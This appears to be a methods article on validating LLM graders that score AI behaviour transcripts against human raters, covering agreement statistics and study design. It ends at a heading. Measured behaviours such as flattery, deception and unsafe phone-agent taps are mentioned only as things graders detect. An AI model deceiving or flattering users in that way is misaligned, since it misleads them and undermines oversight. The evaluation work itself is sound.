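# Rater disagreement and the accuracy limit of automated graders of model behaviour

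## Why a grader's measured accuracy stops rising

An automated grader is a language model that reads a transcript of another AI model's behaviour and returns a verdict or score, such as whether the model flattered the user or how seriously it deceived them. Papers also call graders judges, autoraters or autograders. AI developers and safety researchers use them because a single behavioural test can produce hundreds of transcripts, and expert readers are slow and expensive. To check a grader, people label a sample of the same transcripts and count how often the grader's verdicts match their own. They usually then edit the grader's instructions and measure again, but after a few rounds the measured accuracy stops rising. They must then decide whether to keep editing, switch to another model or go back to the human labels, and they can't tell which to do from the measured accuracy alone.

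*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic released in December 2025. Given a written description of a behaviour, a model invents scenarios likely to bring it out and plays them through with the model under test. A grader then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the headline result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. During development, the team repeatedly read transcripts, noted where the grader went wrong and revised its instructions. Once the instructions were final, they hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 different models grade the same 40. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

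### What the grader reads, and what people compare it with

A grader receives a transcript and a grader prompt. The core of the prompt is the rubric, which defines the behaviour and sets the rules for labelling it. The prompt may also include examples, reasoning steps and a required output format. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a current implementation of the tool, turns a user's description of a behaviour into test scenarios and a judging rubric. One model simulates the user and any tools, a second is the target of the test, and a third reads and scores the finished transcript.

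A rater is a person who labels the same transcripts as the grader. People score the grader against a reference label, which is a human label that may come from one rater or from several combined. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes the common practice of treating human ratings as the gold standard and computing exact matches for categories or correlations for numerical scores.

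Exact matching makes a grader look better than it is when one answer dominates. If a grader and a rater each answer "no" on 95% of transcripts, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### What 0.86 on 40 transcripts can support

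The Spearman correlation measures how closely the grader and the raters agree on the order of the transcripts. It is the ordinary correlation between their two lists of scores after each score is replaced by its rank in its own list, with tied scores sharing an average rank. A value of 1 means the grader and raters put the transcripts in the same order, and 0 means the two orders have no consistent relation. The correlation doesn't measure whether the grader's scores are higher or lower overall than the raters'. Suppose no human score in a sample was above 8 and the grader scored every transcript two points higher than the raters did. The Spearman correlation would be 1, but every transcript the raters had scored 5 or 6 would now reach Bloom's threshold of 7.

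Gupta and colleagues also compared levels by sorting scores into low, medium and high bands, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed best in the low and high bands. They found no systematic error in the few cases of major disagreement. Some of those transcripts contained a lot of technical jargon, and in others the human and the model had interpreted a borderline behaviour differently.

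Forty transcripts give only an imprecise estimate of the correlation. Anthropic gives no interval for it, but a common way to approximate one is to convert the correlation *r* to *z* = artanh(*r*), take √((1 + *r*²/2)/(*n* − 3)) as the standard error, go 1.96 standard errors in each direction and convert back. With *r* = 0.86 and *n* = 40, *z* is 1.29 and the standard error is 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93. For Sonnet 4.5 it runs from about 0.54 to 0.87. The team also chose the transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. The same grader would probably show a lower correlation on a suite where most transcripts score near one end of the scale.

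The appendix to *Bloom* does not report how many people labelled the transcripts or how closely they agreed, and nothing else Anthropic published about Bloom shows whether a grader could do better than 0.86. If two careful people would often rank these 40 transcripts differently, 0.86 may be about as close a match as any grader could reach, but if they would rank them in nearly the same order, Opus 4.1 is still making errors that could be removed.

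Having a second person label part of the sample can help show whether the grader or the category is limiting agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. One expert labelled 320 responses, and another labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels. On one category, the outcome of the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between the grader and the human labels and 0.54 between the two experts, so the category itself may be limiting agreement. Many teams don't use a second rater. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had three different models grade every transcript but reports no comparison with human labels.

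### What can hold the figure down

If one reference label in ten is wrong at random, a grader that never makes a mistake will have a measured accuracy of 90%. This is the ceiling, the highest expected accuracy that any grader can reach against a given kind of reference label. A grader at or near the ceiling is label-limited, and only better labels can raise its score. The ceiling depends on how many raters contribute to each label and how much they disagree, so calculating it requires repeated ratings of the same items.

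Some graders and classifiers are clearly far below the accuracy limit set by label errors. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a speech dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, an estimated 97.1% of the labels are correct, but the best model scores 86.1%. The estimate is based on only one listener and 197 clips, but even a large error would leave most of the 11-point gap in place.

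Bad reference labels can also make a grader look worse than it is. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) used a grader to decide whether a model had answered from the text in front of it or from memory. Over four versions of the grader prompt, the grader's kappa with the reference, apparently an automatic word-matching metric, went from 0.63 to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.51. One author then labelled 100 outputs without seeing either verdict. On the 60 where grader and metric disagreed, the author's label matched the grader's 39 times and the metric's 14 times. These are one person's labels on a sample deliberately heavy in disagreements, but they make it likely that the team had been revising a fairly good grader to match a less accurate reference.

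A grader below the ceiling is prompt-limited if a better grader prompt would remove its errors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from classifying students' chats with an AI tutor. The grader prompt treated "I don't know" as a possible sign that a student was about to demand the answer, but the human raters consistently counted it as engagement, a convention that nobody had written into the codebook. Rewriting that rule raised kappa on the affected category from 0.64 to 0.73.

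A grader is model-limited if its errors persist under every prompt tried and removing them takes a different or retrained model. In Bloom's validation, correlation with the hand labels varied widely between models. A chart that Anthropic published with the release puts GPT-5 at 0.47, o4-mini at 0.27 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.23. A team that built its grader on o4-mini and saw the correlation settle near 0.3 would have been wrong to blame noisy labels, because Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 on the same labels. It is less certain that the model itself was at fault. Gupta and colleagues had refined the prompt on the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they allow that the weakest graders may need considerable extra guidance, which would make those graders prompt-limited.

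Variation between a grader's runs also lowers its measured accuracy. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so the same transcript can get different verdicts on different runs. When Gupta and colleagues scored each of 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied widely. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on a yes/no test of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Agreement between runs, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, from 79.4% to 80.6%, and Llama's from 59.1% to 61.4%, but switching the randomness off did not help.

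A grader's scores can be consistent and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, found that temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat runs, depending on the model. Temperature hardly affected how severely the models marked. Averaging more runs "sharpens a biased estimate", in the paper's words, because it reduces the variation between runs but not the bias in severity.

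Finally, the raters may have had information that the grader lacked. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read the majority opinion and the dissent together when labelling the philosophy behind US Supreme Court opinions. Every model tested agreed with them more often when it also received both opinions at once. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), the graders lacked information about the standard to apply. When they looked for privacy leaks in 60 responses, their average kappa with the authors' labels was 0.45, and it rose to 0.54 and then 0.59 as they received more of what other people had written about the same prompts.

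*EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate software through its screens, found the largest effect of this kind. With the same grader model and transcripts, agreement with people was 58% to 72% when the grader worked from raw screenshots and 89% to 97% when it worked from evidence already extracted from them. The screenshots presumably contained most of that evidence, so a model with better vision might have closed part of the gap unaided. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap came from missing information and how much from a weak model. A team can at least keep the raters from knowing more than the grader by giving both the same material, as *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, did with its three experts.

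### Why the curve looks the same in every case

Editing part of a grader's prompt removes only the errors caused by that part. When the remaining errors come from the labels, the model, random variation or missing information, further edits fix some mistakes but introduce others, and accuracy stops rising. Accuracy also stops rising when the prompt does cause the errors but the editors are changing the wrong part of it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports six rounds of tuning on a grader that scores the quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5.

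| Round | Change to the grader prompt | Exact match | Matches out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to curb leniency | 44.4% | 24 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 |
| 4 | Added reasoning and verification steps | 44.4% | 24 |
| 5 | Score caps for a second class of leak | 42.6% | 23 |
| 6 | Written rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 |

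After five rounds, accuracy had plateaued at 46%. Wahi then reversed the order of the output so that the model wrote its reasons before giving a score, and accuracy rose to 51.9% with the rubric unchanged. The evidence is slight, because the gain over the original prompt is only three directories and people supplied only 15 of the 54 reference scores (a model calibrated on those 15 supplied the rest). Still, accuracy of at least 51.9% was evidently possible with these labels, so the plateau was not due to their limit, though it could easily have been blamed on them. With so few items, a small real improvement could also be missed among the fluctuations in accuracy.

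Common stopping rules do not allow for this. Chen and colleagues suggest that further refinement is unlikely to help once two consecutive rounds each improve kappa by less than 0.02, and they call agreement between human raters "a natural ceiling". A similar two-round rule, applied to exact match, would have ended Wahi's tuning after round 3.

The second rule does no better on Chen and colleagues' own data. Their first experiment took 21 rounds to raise overall kappa from 0.77 to 0.78. In their abstract, they describe the 0.78 reached in a later experiment as equal to human reliability, but that figure is the two raters' agreement on student intent alone. Across all three categories, the raters' agreement was 0.89. On the other two categories, the first experiment's grader scored 0.77 and 0.73, higher than the raters' agreement with each other (0.73 and 0.70). One reason is that the reference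 labels were a consensus reached after discussion, which is usually more consistent than either rater alone. Another is that the team had tuned the prompt on the same 80 sessions it used for scoring.

The team therefore has to start by measuring how much the human labels vary, which experiments on the grader alone can't show. Several people label the same transcripts independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Their disagreement gives an estimate of the accuracy ceiling for the kind of reference label in use, and the team can test whether the grader falls below it by more than chance would explain. If it does, the team then traces the remaining errors by changing the prompt, the model, the number of runs and the material the grader sees, one at a time. The results show whether another round of prompt edits is worthwhile. If the grader is already at the ceiling, the money is better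 spent on improving the labels, or the team can stop.

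## Collecting repeated ratings and measuring how much raters disagree

Rater noise is variation in a transcript's label that depends on who labels it or when. To measure both kinds, a team has two or more raters label the same sample independently, then has some of them relabel part of it later.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to collect repeated ratings. It presents a benchmark for AI agents that operate smartphones, made up of 700 moments at which an agent's next tap could do harm, for example when a user has asked for a song and the app shows a payment page. Each action counts as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. Two product-operations professionals from the internet industry independently labelled 200 actions by eight models, and 198 of these received complete labels from both. The two agreed on 86.1% of the 158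 representative actions (kappa 0.78) and 85.0% of the 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75).

### Running the study

The transcripts should come from the same pool as the ones the grader will score, and the team should sample them in the same way. Adding extra borderline cases is worthwhile because raters differ most on them, but the team must then report those cases separately, as Tang and colleagues did, or weight them down to their true share. Suppose raters agree on 95% of ordinary transcripts and 60% of borderline ones. If borderline transcripts make up 5% of the evaluation but 20% of the sample, raw agreement is 88% in the sample and 93% in the evaluation.

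Raters need the same material and rubric as the grader. Each of the two experts saw the user's instruction, the earlier steps, the screenshot, the agent's proposed action and a protocol stating what the agent may do without asking. The team hid the model's name, the reference label, the automatic score and the other expert's labels. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users' expectations influence their ratings of language models, also used blinded raters to check its grader. The three raters used the grader's rubrics but didn't know which model had helped with a submission, what the participant had heard about that model, or how the grader had scored the result.

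The rubric should also settle awkward cases in advance. Tang and colleagues told their experts to count incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions as failures to do anything useful, unless the action did the unsafe thing anyway. Without such a rule, two careful raters could label a misplaced tap differently because of a gap in the instructions. The experts could also flag a case as ambiguous, which separates confident "unsafe" labels from guesses.

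Raters can also use a rubric consistently but in a way its writers didn't intend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, asked five people to score responses separately for sycophancy and for refusal. The raters' sycophancy scores and their reversed refusal scores correlated at 0.71, whereas the grader's correlated at 0.07 on the same responses. The raters had treated refusing as nearly the same thing as not flattering. No measure of agreement on sycophancy alone would have revealed this, though the audit doesn't settle whether the raters were wrong. A short pilot in which raters explain a few of their labels can show how they interpret the rubric before the main study begins.

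Working conditions also affect the labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. It recommends hourly rates based on how long the work really takes, because a flat fee per item rewards speed.

For every label, the team should store the transcript, a permanent identifier for the rater, the date, the position in that rater's queue and any flag. Each rater should get the transcripts in a different random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones. The team must save all of this before the raters talk to each other. Tang and colleagues computed agreement from the original labels before a third expert settled the disputed cases.

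### Asking raters to repeat themselves

Two experts who disagree on 14% of cases may hold different views of what is unsafe, or each may be a little inconsistent in their own labelling. Repeat labels from the same expert can distinguish these explanations, but Tang and colleagues can't tell which applies because neither expert labelled any case twice.

Take a single transcript and a yes/no rubric. Rater A would say "yes" with probability *p* and rater B with probability *q*. The chance that they disagree is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

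[*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)².

Rater A would contradict an earlier label of her own with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and rater B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so the square bracket is the average of these two rates. The last term comes from a lasting difference between the raters. The same split holds for averages over a whole sample. If raters agree with themselves 90% of the time and with each other 82%, then 10 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement come from their own inconsistency and 8 from differences between them.

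Separating a rater's own inconsistency from differences between raters requires the second label to be a fresh judgement. A rater who remembers her first answer will look more consistent than she is, and the team will attribute too much of the disagreement to differences between raters. Repeats should therefore come weeks later if possible, mixed in with new transcripts and with the earlier label hidden.

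In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) collected repeated ratings on an unusually large scale. Their dataset holds more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, labelled negative, neutral or positive, mostly by 83 native speakers. They deliberately had about 15% of the tweets labelled twice, either by the same person or by two different people, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

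Two people had labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement was 0.59 and 0.76, but agreement between annotators was only 0.34, so much of the disagreement must have come from a lasting difference in how the two read the tweets. One person had labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets, and their self-agreement was only 0.24 on the 40,116 tweets they saw twice. Because this annotator was so inconsistent, their agreement of 0.12 with a second annotator can't establish that sentiment in Spanish tweets is hard to judge.

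By the formula above, the expected agreement between two raters can't exceed their average self-agreement. Self-agreement was higher in every dataset that had both measures, except for a collection of tweets containing emojis, where it was 0.54 and agreement between annotators was 0.60. That collection drew on all the languages and included about 20,000 of the unreliable Spanish tweets. After Mozetič and colleagues removed these, self-agreement rose to 0.72 and agreement between annotators stayed at 0.60. Self-agreement that is lower than agreement between raters is therefore a reason to check for one bad rater or a mismatch between the samples used for the two measures.

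As a rule of thumb, Mozetič and colleagues propose an alpha above 0.6 for self-agreement and above 0.4 between annotators. They advise against reading agreement below 0.4 as a sign that the task is hard, since it more often points to a fault in the labelling process. These thresholds come from 17 datasets of short social-media posts and may not suit long transcripts of deception. Computing both figures during labelling is easier to defend, because it lets researchers stop or retrain an unreliable rater early. Mozetič and colleagues found the Spanish problem only after paying for more than 250,000 labels.

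### How many transcripts and how many raters

If two raters agree on a share *A* of *n* transcripts, the standard error of that share is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 82% agreement on 30 transcripts, the margin is about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 68% to 96%. With 200 transcripts the margin is about 5 points, and halving that would take 800 transcripts.

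By the same formula, the 85.0% agreement on 40 borderline phone actions has a margin of 11 points. Borderline cases are probably harder to label than ordinary ones, and the data don't show otherwise, since true agreement on them could be a dozen points lower than on the representative actions.

The formula assumes that the transcripts are independent. Ten transcripts from each of 20 scenarios provide less information than 200 unrelated transcripts, because raters who disagree about a scenario will tend to disagree about all ten of its transcripts. Tang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole cases when they computed intervals for kappa, so that actions by different models at the same moment stayed together.

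A fixed number of labels can cover more transcripts or provide more ratings for each one, and published advice on the split conflicts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 labels per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found instead that labelling *n* documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than labelling half as many twice.

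Part of the explanation is that the best split depends on what the team computes from the labels. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, report simulations fitted to five datasets with many raters. They looked for the smallest budget with which they could reliably tell a good model from a slightly worse one. When they scored the models by accuracy against the most common label, one or two labels per item were enough in four of the datasets, though the fifth needed 100. When they compared the full distribution of human answers with the model's, the best number ranged from 40 to 240 labels per item.

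All three studies are about telling two models apart. Measuring rater disagreement is a different problem, because a transcript with only one label contributes nothing. With a fixed number of labels, using three raters per transcript instead of two barely changes the margin of error. Suppose a team collects 600 yes/no labels and any two raters agree 82% of the time on average. Two raters on 300 transcripts give a margin of error of 4.3 points, and three raters on 200 transcripts give 4.1. (With three raters, either all three pairs agree on a transcript or only one pair does. Average agreement of 82% therefore implies that raters are unanimous on 73% of transcripts, and the margin follows from that.) The two-rater design leaves more transcripts for testing the grader, while the three-rater design gives every transcript a majority label and allows estimates of each rater's error rates.

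The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels. A lenient rater who labels 200 transcripts is lenient on all of them, so her labels aren't 200 independent samples of human opinion. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on a set of 350 conversations that all 123 raters had labelled for safety. They simulated a comparison of two models many times by resampling the ratings. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value was 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept each rater's labels together across conversations. In a second dataset, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

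An interval computed by resampling only transcripts therefore describes how the same raters would behave on new transcripts, but not how new raters would behave. A study with two or three raters provides little information about new raters, however many transcripts they label. If the pool of labellers will change, it is better to have eight people label overlapping portions of the sample than to have two people label everything. Pandita and colleagues point out that many datasets lack persistent identifiers for raters, and without them nobody can do this analysis later.

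### Choosing a measure of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts on which two labels match. It is easy to understand, and calculations of the ceiling usually start from it. The other coefficients correct for chance agreement and differ mainly in how they estimate it and what kinds of data they work with.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters who assign categories agree beyond chance. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. If rater A says "yes" to 46% of transcripts and rater B to 32%, chance agreement is 0.46 × 0.32 + 0.54 × 0.68, or 51%. If they actually agree on 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or 0.63.

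Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. For each transcript, it computes the share of rater pairs that agree, so a two-to-one vote counts as one third. It then averages these shares over transcripts and computes chance agreement from how often all the raters together used each label. Different people can rate different transcripts, but every transcript must have the same number of ratings.

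Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled at random. The team chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, two labels are either the same (0) or different (1). For scores, teams usually use the squared difference, so a 3 against a 9 counts for much more than a 3 against a 4. Alpha also allows missing labels, so it is the natural choice when eight raters have each labelled a different part of the sample. Because alpha pools the raters' frequencies, it isn't quite equal to Cohen's kappa when two raters assign categories with no labels missing, although James describes it as equal. In the example with 46% and 32%, alpha on 100 transcripts is 0.62 and kappa is 0.63, and the difference grows as the raters' frequencies diverge.

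The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between transcripts:

ICC = σ²(transcripts) / [σ²(transcripts) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error)].

The middle term in the denominator is the variance due to some raters scoring higher than others overall. ICC(2,1) includes this term, so it measures whether raters give the same scores. ICC(3,1) leaves it out and measures only whether raters are consistent apart from a constant offset. The offset matters when a grader's results depend on a threshold, as with Bloom's share of transcripts scoring 7 or more, so ICC(2,1) is safer to report for such graders.

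| Measure | Data it suits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, pairs of raters | Makes no allowance for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | Sensitive to how common the behaviour is |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scores, two raters | Depends on the penalty chosen for near misses |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, three or more raters | Needs equal numbers of labels per transcript |
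| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scores, any number of raters, gaps allowed | Depends on how the team counts disagreement |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, two or more raters | Several versions, which can differ widely |

Each version of the ICC also has a form for the average of *k* raters, which divides the rater and error terms by *k*. Using this form for a single rater's labels overstates their reliability, so a team whose reference label comes from one rater needs the single-rater form. If each of nine raters has a reliability of 0.50, their average has a reliability of 0.90. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports single-rater values of 0.49 to 0.55 but describes the averaged ratings as acceptable, and a reader who saw only the averaged result would think the individual raters were much more reliable than they are. The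 difference is sometimes harmless. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a test of two graders running on local hardware, reports 0.996 for the average of nine annotators, which implies about 0.965 for one annotator, in line with the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs.

Exact agreement is too strict a measure for ordered scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had three people score 300 items. Pairs of raters gave exactly the same score 51% of the time and came within one point of each other 79% of the time, and alpha with an ordered scale was 0.69. Three model graders scored the same items and agreed more closely, with an alpha of 0.82, but models can share mistakes, so their agreement is no substitute for measuring agreement among the human raters. When the team applies a threshold to the scores, it should measure agreement both on the scores and on whether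 each score falls above or below the threshold.

Each of these coefficients needs a confidence interval, which the bootstrap gives without special formulas. A program draws transcripts at random with replacement, keeping all the labels of each transcript together, until it has a sample as large as the original. It computes the coefficient on that sample, then repeats both steps at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the phone-use study, the interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.87 on the representative actions and 0.57 to 0.91 on the borderline ones.

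Verbal labels such as "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement add little. James notes that not all researchers accept the cut-offs behind them, and the same kappa can mean quite different things depending on whether the behaviour is common or rare.

### What happens when the behaviour is rare

Kappa falls as a behaviour gets rarer, even if percent agreement stays the same, and many behaviours that safety researchers look for are uncommon. Suppose two raters label 100 transcripts and agree on 90. If each says "yes" to 50 of them, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. If each says "yes" to only 10, chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44.

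| | Half are positive | A tenth are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "yes" | 45 | 5 |
| Only one says "yes" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "no" | 45 | 85 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low kappa seems informative here, though some consider it a defect. When the behaviour is common, the second rater confirms a "yes" 45 times in 50, but when it is rare, only 5 times in 10. A team measuring how often a model deceives users would then be relying on positive labels that a second person confirms only half the time, even though 90% agreement makes the labels look sound.

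James lists Gwet's AC1 as an alternative that is more stable when one category dominates. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the overall share of positives. In the rare case that is 0.18, and AC1 comes to 0.88, higher than the 0.80 it gives when half the transcripts are positive. AC1 is therefore a poor choice when the positives matter most. It is better to report kappa alongside the raw counts and the share of one rater's positives that the other rater also marks positive.

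Rare behaviours also widen the interval, because the number of positive transcripts limits precision more than the total sample size does. *The Granularity Gap* compared its grader with the human panel on 73 responses, only 9 of which were positive, and the 95% interval for kappa ran from 0.42 to 1.00. If one transcript in twenty is positive, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 positives and have much the same problem. The remedy is to include extra transcripts that are likely to be positive, such as those the grader has flagged, and to weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The sample must still include plenty of transcripts that the grader passed, or the study will not find the positives that the grader missed.

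### Separating strictness from random error

If raters A and B disagree on 18 of 100 transcripts, their percent agreement is 82% whether each alone says "yes" on 9 of them or A alone says "yes" on 16 and B alone on 2. In the second case, A is applying a lower threshold for "yes". Counting the direction of disagreements is a good first test for this, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 2 only about once in 760 sets of 18 flips. The distinction matters because combining several labels, like averaging a grader's runs, reduces random error but not a shared or consistent bias.

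With three or more raters, a team can also estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard model for this in 1979. It assumes that each transcript has a true category and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label to transcripts in each category. For a yes/no rubric, each rater therefore has two rates, one for labelling a true "yes" correctly and one for labelling a true "no" as "yes".

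The fitting procedure provisionally treats the majority labels as correct and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates and the overall share of positives. It then uses these estimates to compute the probability that each transcript is truly positive, giving more weight to reliable raters. These probabilities replace the majority labels, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

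The result can differ a lot from a majority vote. Suppose 10% of transcripts are positive and three raters each catch 90% of them. Raters A and B wrongly flag 30% of negatives, and rater C wrongly flags 2%. If A and B say "yes" and C says "no", the odds that the transcript is positive are (0.1/0.9) × (0.9/0.3) × (0.9/0.3) × (0.1/0.98), or about 0.10, which is a probability of 9%. If A and C say "yes" and B says "no", the majority is still two to one for "yes", but the same calculation gives 68%.

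With a yes/no rubric, two raters aren't enough to estimate each rater's error rates. Their labels give four counts, and so three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the share of positives and two error rates for each rater. With three raters, there are seven independent proportions and seven unknowns. The model also assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated on transcripts with the same true category. If all three misread the rubric in the same way, their shared error will be counted as correct and their estimated error rates will be very low. This also happens to a lesser degree when some transcripts are harder than others for every rater.

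For scores, a more natural tool is a regression model with a severity term for each rater. A widely used version is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted it separately to human raters and to language models that had scored summaries. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality being scored, the model is

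log[*P*(score = *c* + 1)/*P*(score = *c*)] = θ − ρ − τ(*c*),

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater and τ(*c*) is how hard it is to move up from score *c* to the next one. A rater who is one unit more severe than average multiplies the odds of the higher score by 0.37. On a yes/no rubric, a transcript that an average rater would flag half the time gets a flag from this rater 27% of the time, while one that an average rater would flag 95% of the time still gets a flag 87% of the time. Strictness therefore shows up mainly in borderline transcripts, which is another reason to include enough of them.

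The word "severity" can mislead when a high score means bad behaviour. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a model of this type on hate-speech labels. It fixed the scale using human annotators alone, then estimated where language models fell on it. Every language model had a lower severity than the median human, which here means it flagged content more readily. Most people would call that stricter. Language models from the same provider could have very different severities, so a team can't assume that a new version of its grader will keep the old one's threshold.

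*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, develops a similar approach specifically for automated graders. Its regression predicts each score from the grader, the model that produced the response and the question being answered. An optional term for each combination of grader and question picks up graders, human or model, that are lenient only on certain questions. The fitting is Bayesian, so every estimate comes with a range of plausible values, and the estimate for a grader who has labelled only a few items also draws on data from the other graders.

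In one example, Dubois and colleagues split a low agreement figure into its causes. In simulated data on four questions, alpha across human and automated graders was below zero, which means agreement was worse than chance. The regression showed that humans scored consistently higher than the automated graders and that hardly any of the disagreement was specific to particular questions. Dubois and colleagues then used the fitted model to generate the scores that graders would have given without their individual offsets. Alpha for those scores was much higher, so most of the disagreement had come from steady offsets. The offsets were built into the simulated data, so the example shows that the method can find them but not how common this pattern is among real raters. The models are available in the institute's HiBayES package, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues describe in *HiBayES* as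 a framework for evaluation data with a nested structure.

Severity models require raters to label overlapping sets of transcripts. If one person labels all the Croatian transcripts and others label all the Serbian ones, the team can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the people or the transcripts. Mozetič and colleagues had data like this and concluded that it was better not to merge the sets. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises two further assumptions in the usual models, that a rater is equally strict with every subject and that her strictness stays the same from the first item to the last. If a rater becomes more lenient over a week of labelling, the second assumption is false, and her repeat labels will look like random inconsistency. If the team has stored the order and date of each label, it can detect the drift by comparing her early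 and late labels.

### How these studies go wrong

The most damaging mistake is to let raters see the grader's verdict. Raters who are unsure can just accept it, which raises the grader's measured accuracy and hides disagreement between raters. If two raters working independently would disagree on 18 of 100 transcripts, but both accept the grader's verdict on 6 of those, their agreement rises from 82% to 88% even though neither has become more reliable.

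Reviewing someone else's label has the same weakness. While building their benchmark, Tang and colleagues had reviewers check candidate cases with the first label visible. The reviewers marked 384 labels as correct and 59 as wrong, and skipped 34. Excluding skips, they accepted 87% of the labels. This is close to the 86% agreement between the two blind experts but measures something different, because a reviewer who accepts a label as defensible might well have chosen another without seeing it. Tang and colleagues therefore describe these reviews as sequential quality control and take their agreement figures from the separate blind study.

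A second mistake is to count adjudicated labels as independent ones. If two raters agree on 82 of 100 transcripts, and a third person settles the other 18 by siding with each of them half the time, rater A will match the final label on 91 transcripts, because her own label helped to produce it. The 91% is a poor estimate of how often another independent rater would match her. Labels that raters revised after a meeting aren't independent either, even if the revisions were sensible. Teams often overwrite the original labels at this stage, and can then no longer measure how much the raters originally disagreed.

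The sample of repeated labels can also be too easy. Teams often double-label the first batch, which they chose to illustrate the rubric, or drop transcripts that raters skipped or marked as unclear. If raters agree on 95% of the easiest 80% of an evaluation and on 55% of the rest, overall agreement is 87%, but measuring only the easy part gives 95%. Any accuracy ceiling computed from that figure will be too high, and a grader whose measured accuracy is already limited by the labels will seem to have room for improvement.

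## Computing the highest accuracy the labels allow

If two raters agree on 82% of transcripts, the highest accuracy a grader can reach against one rater's labels is somewhere between 82% and 90%, so a grader may be able to match a rater more often than another rater does. When the reference label is the majority vote of three raters, the limit can be as high as 97%.

### The belief that agreement is the ceiling

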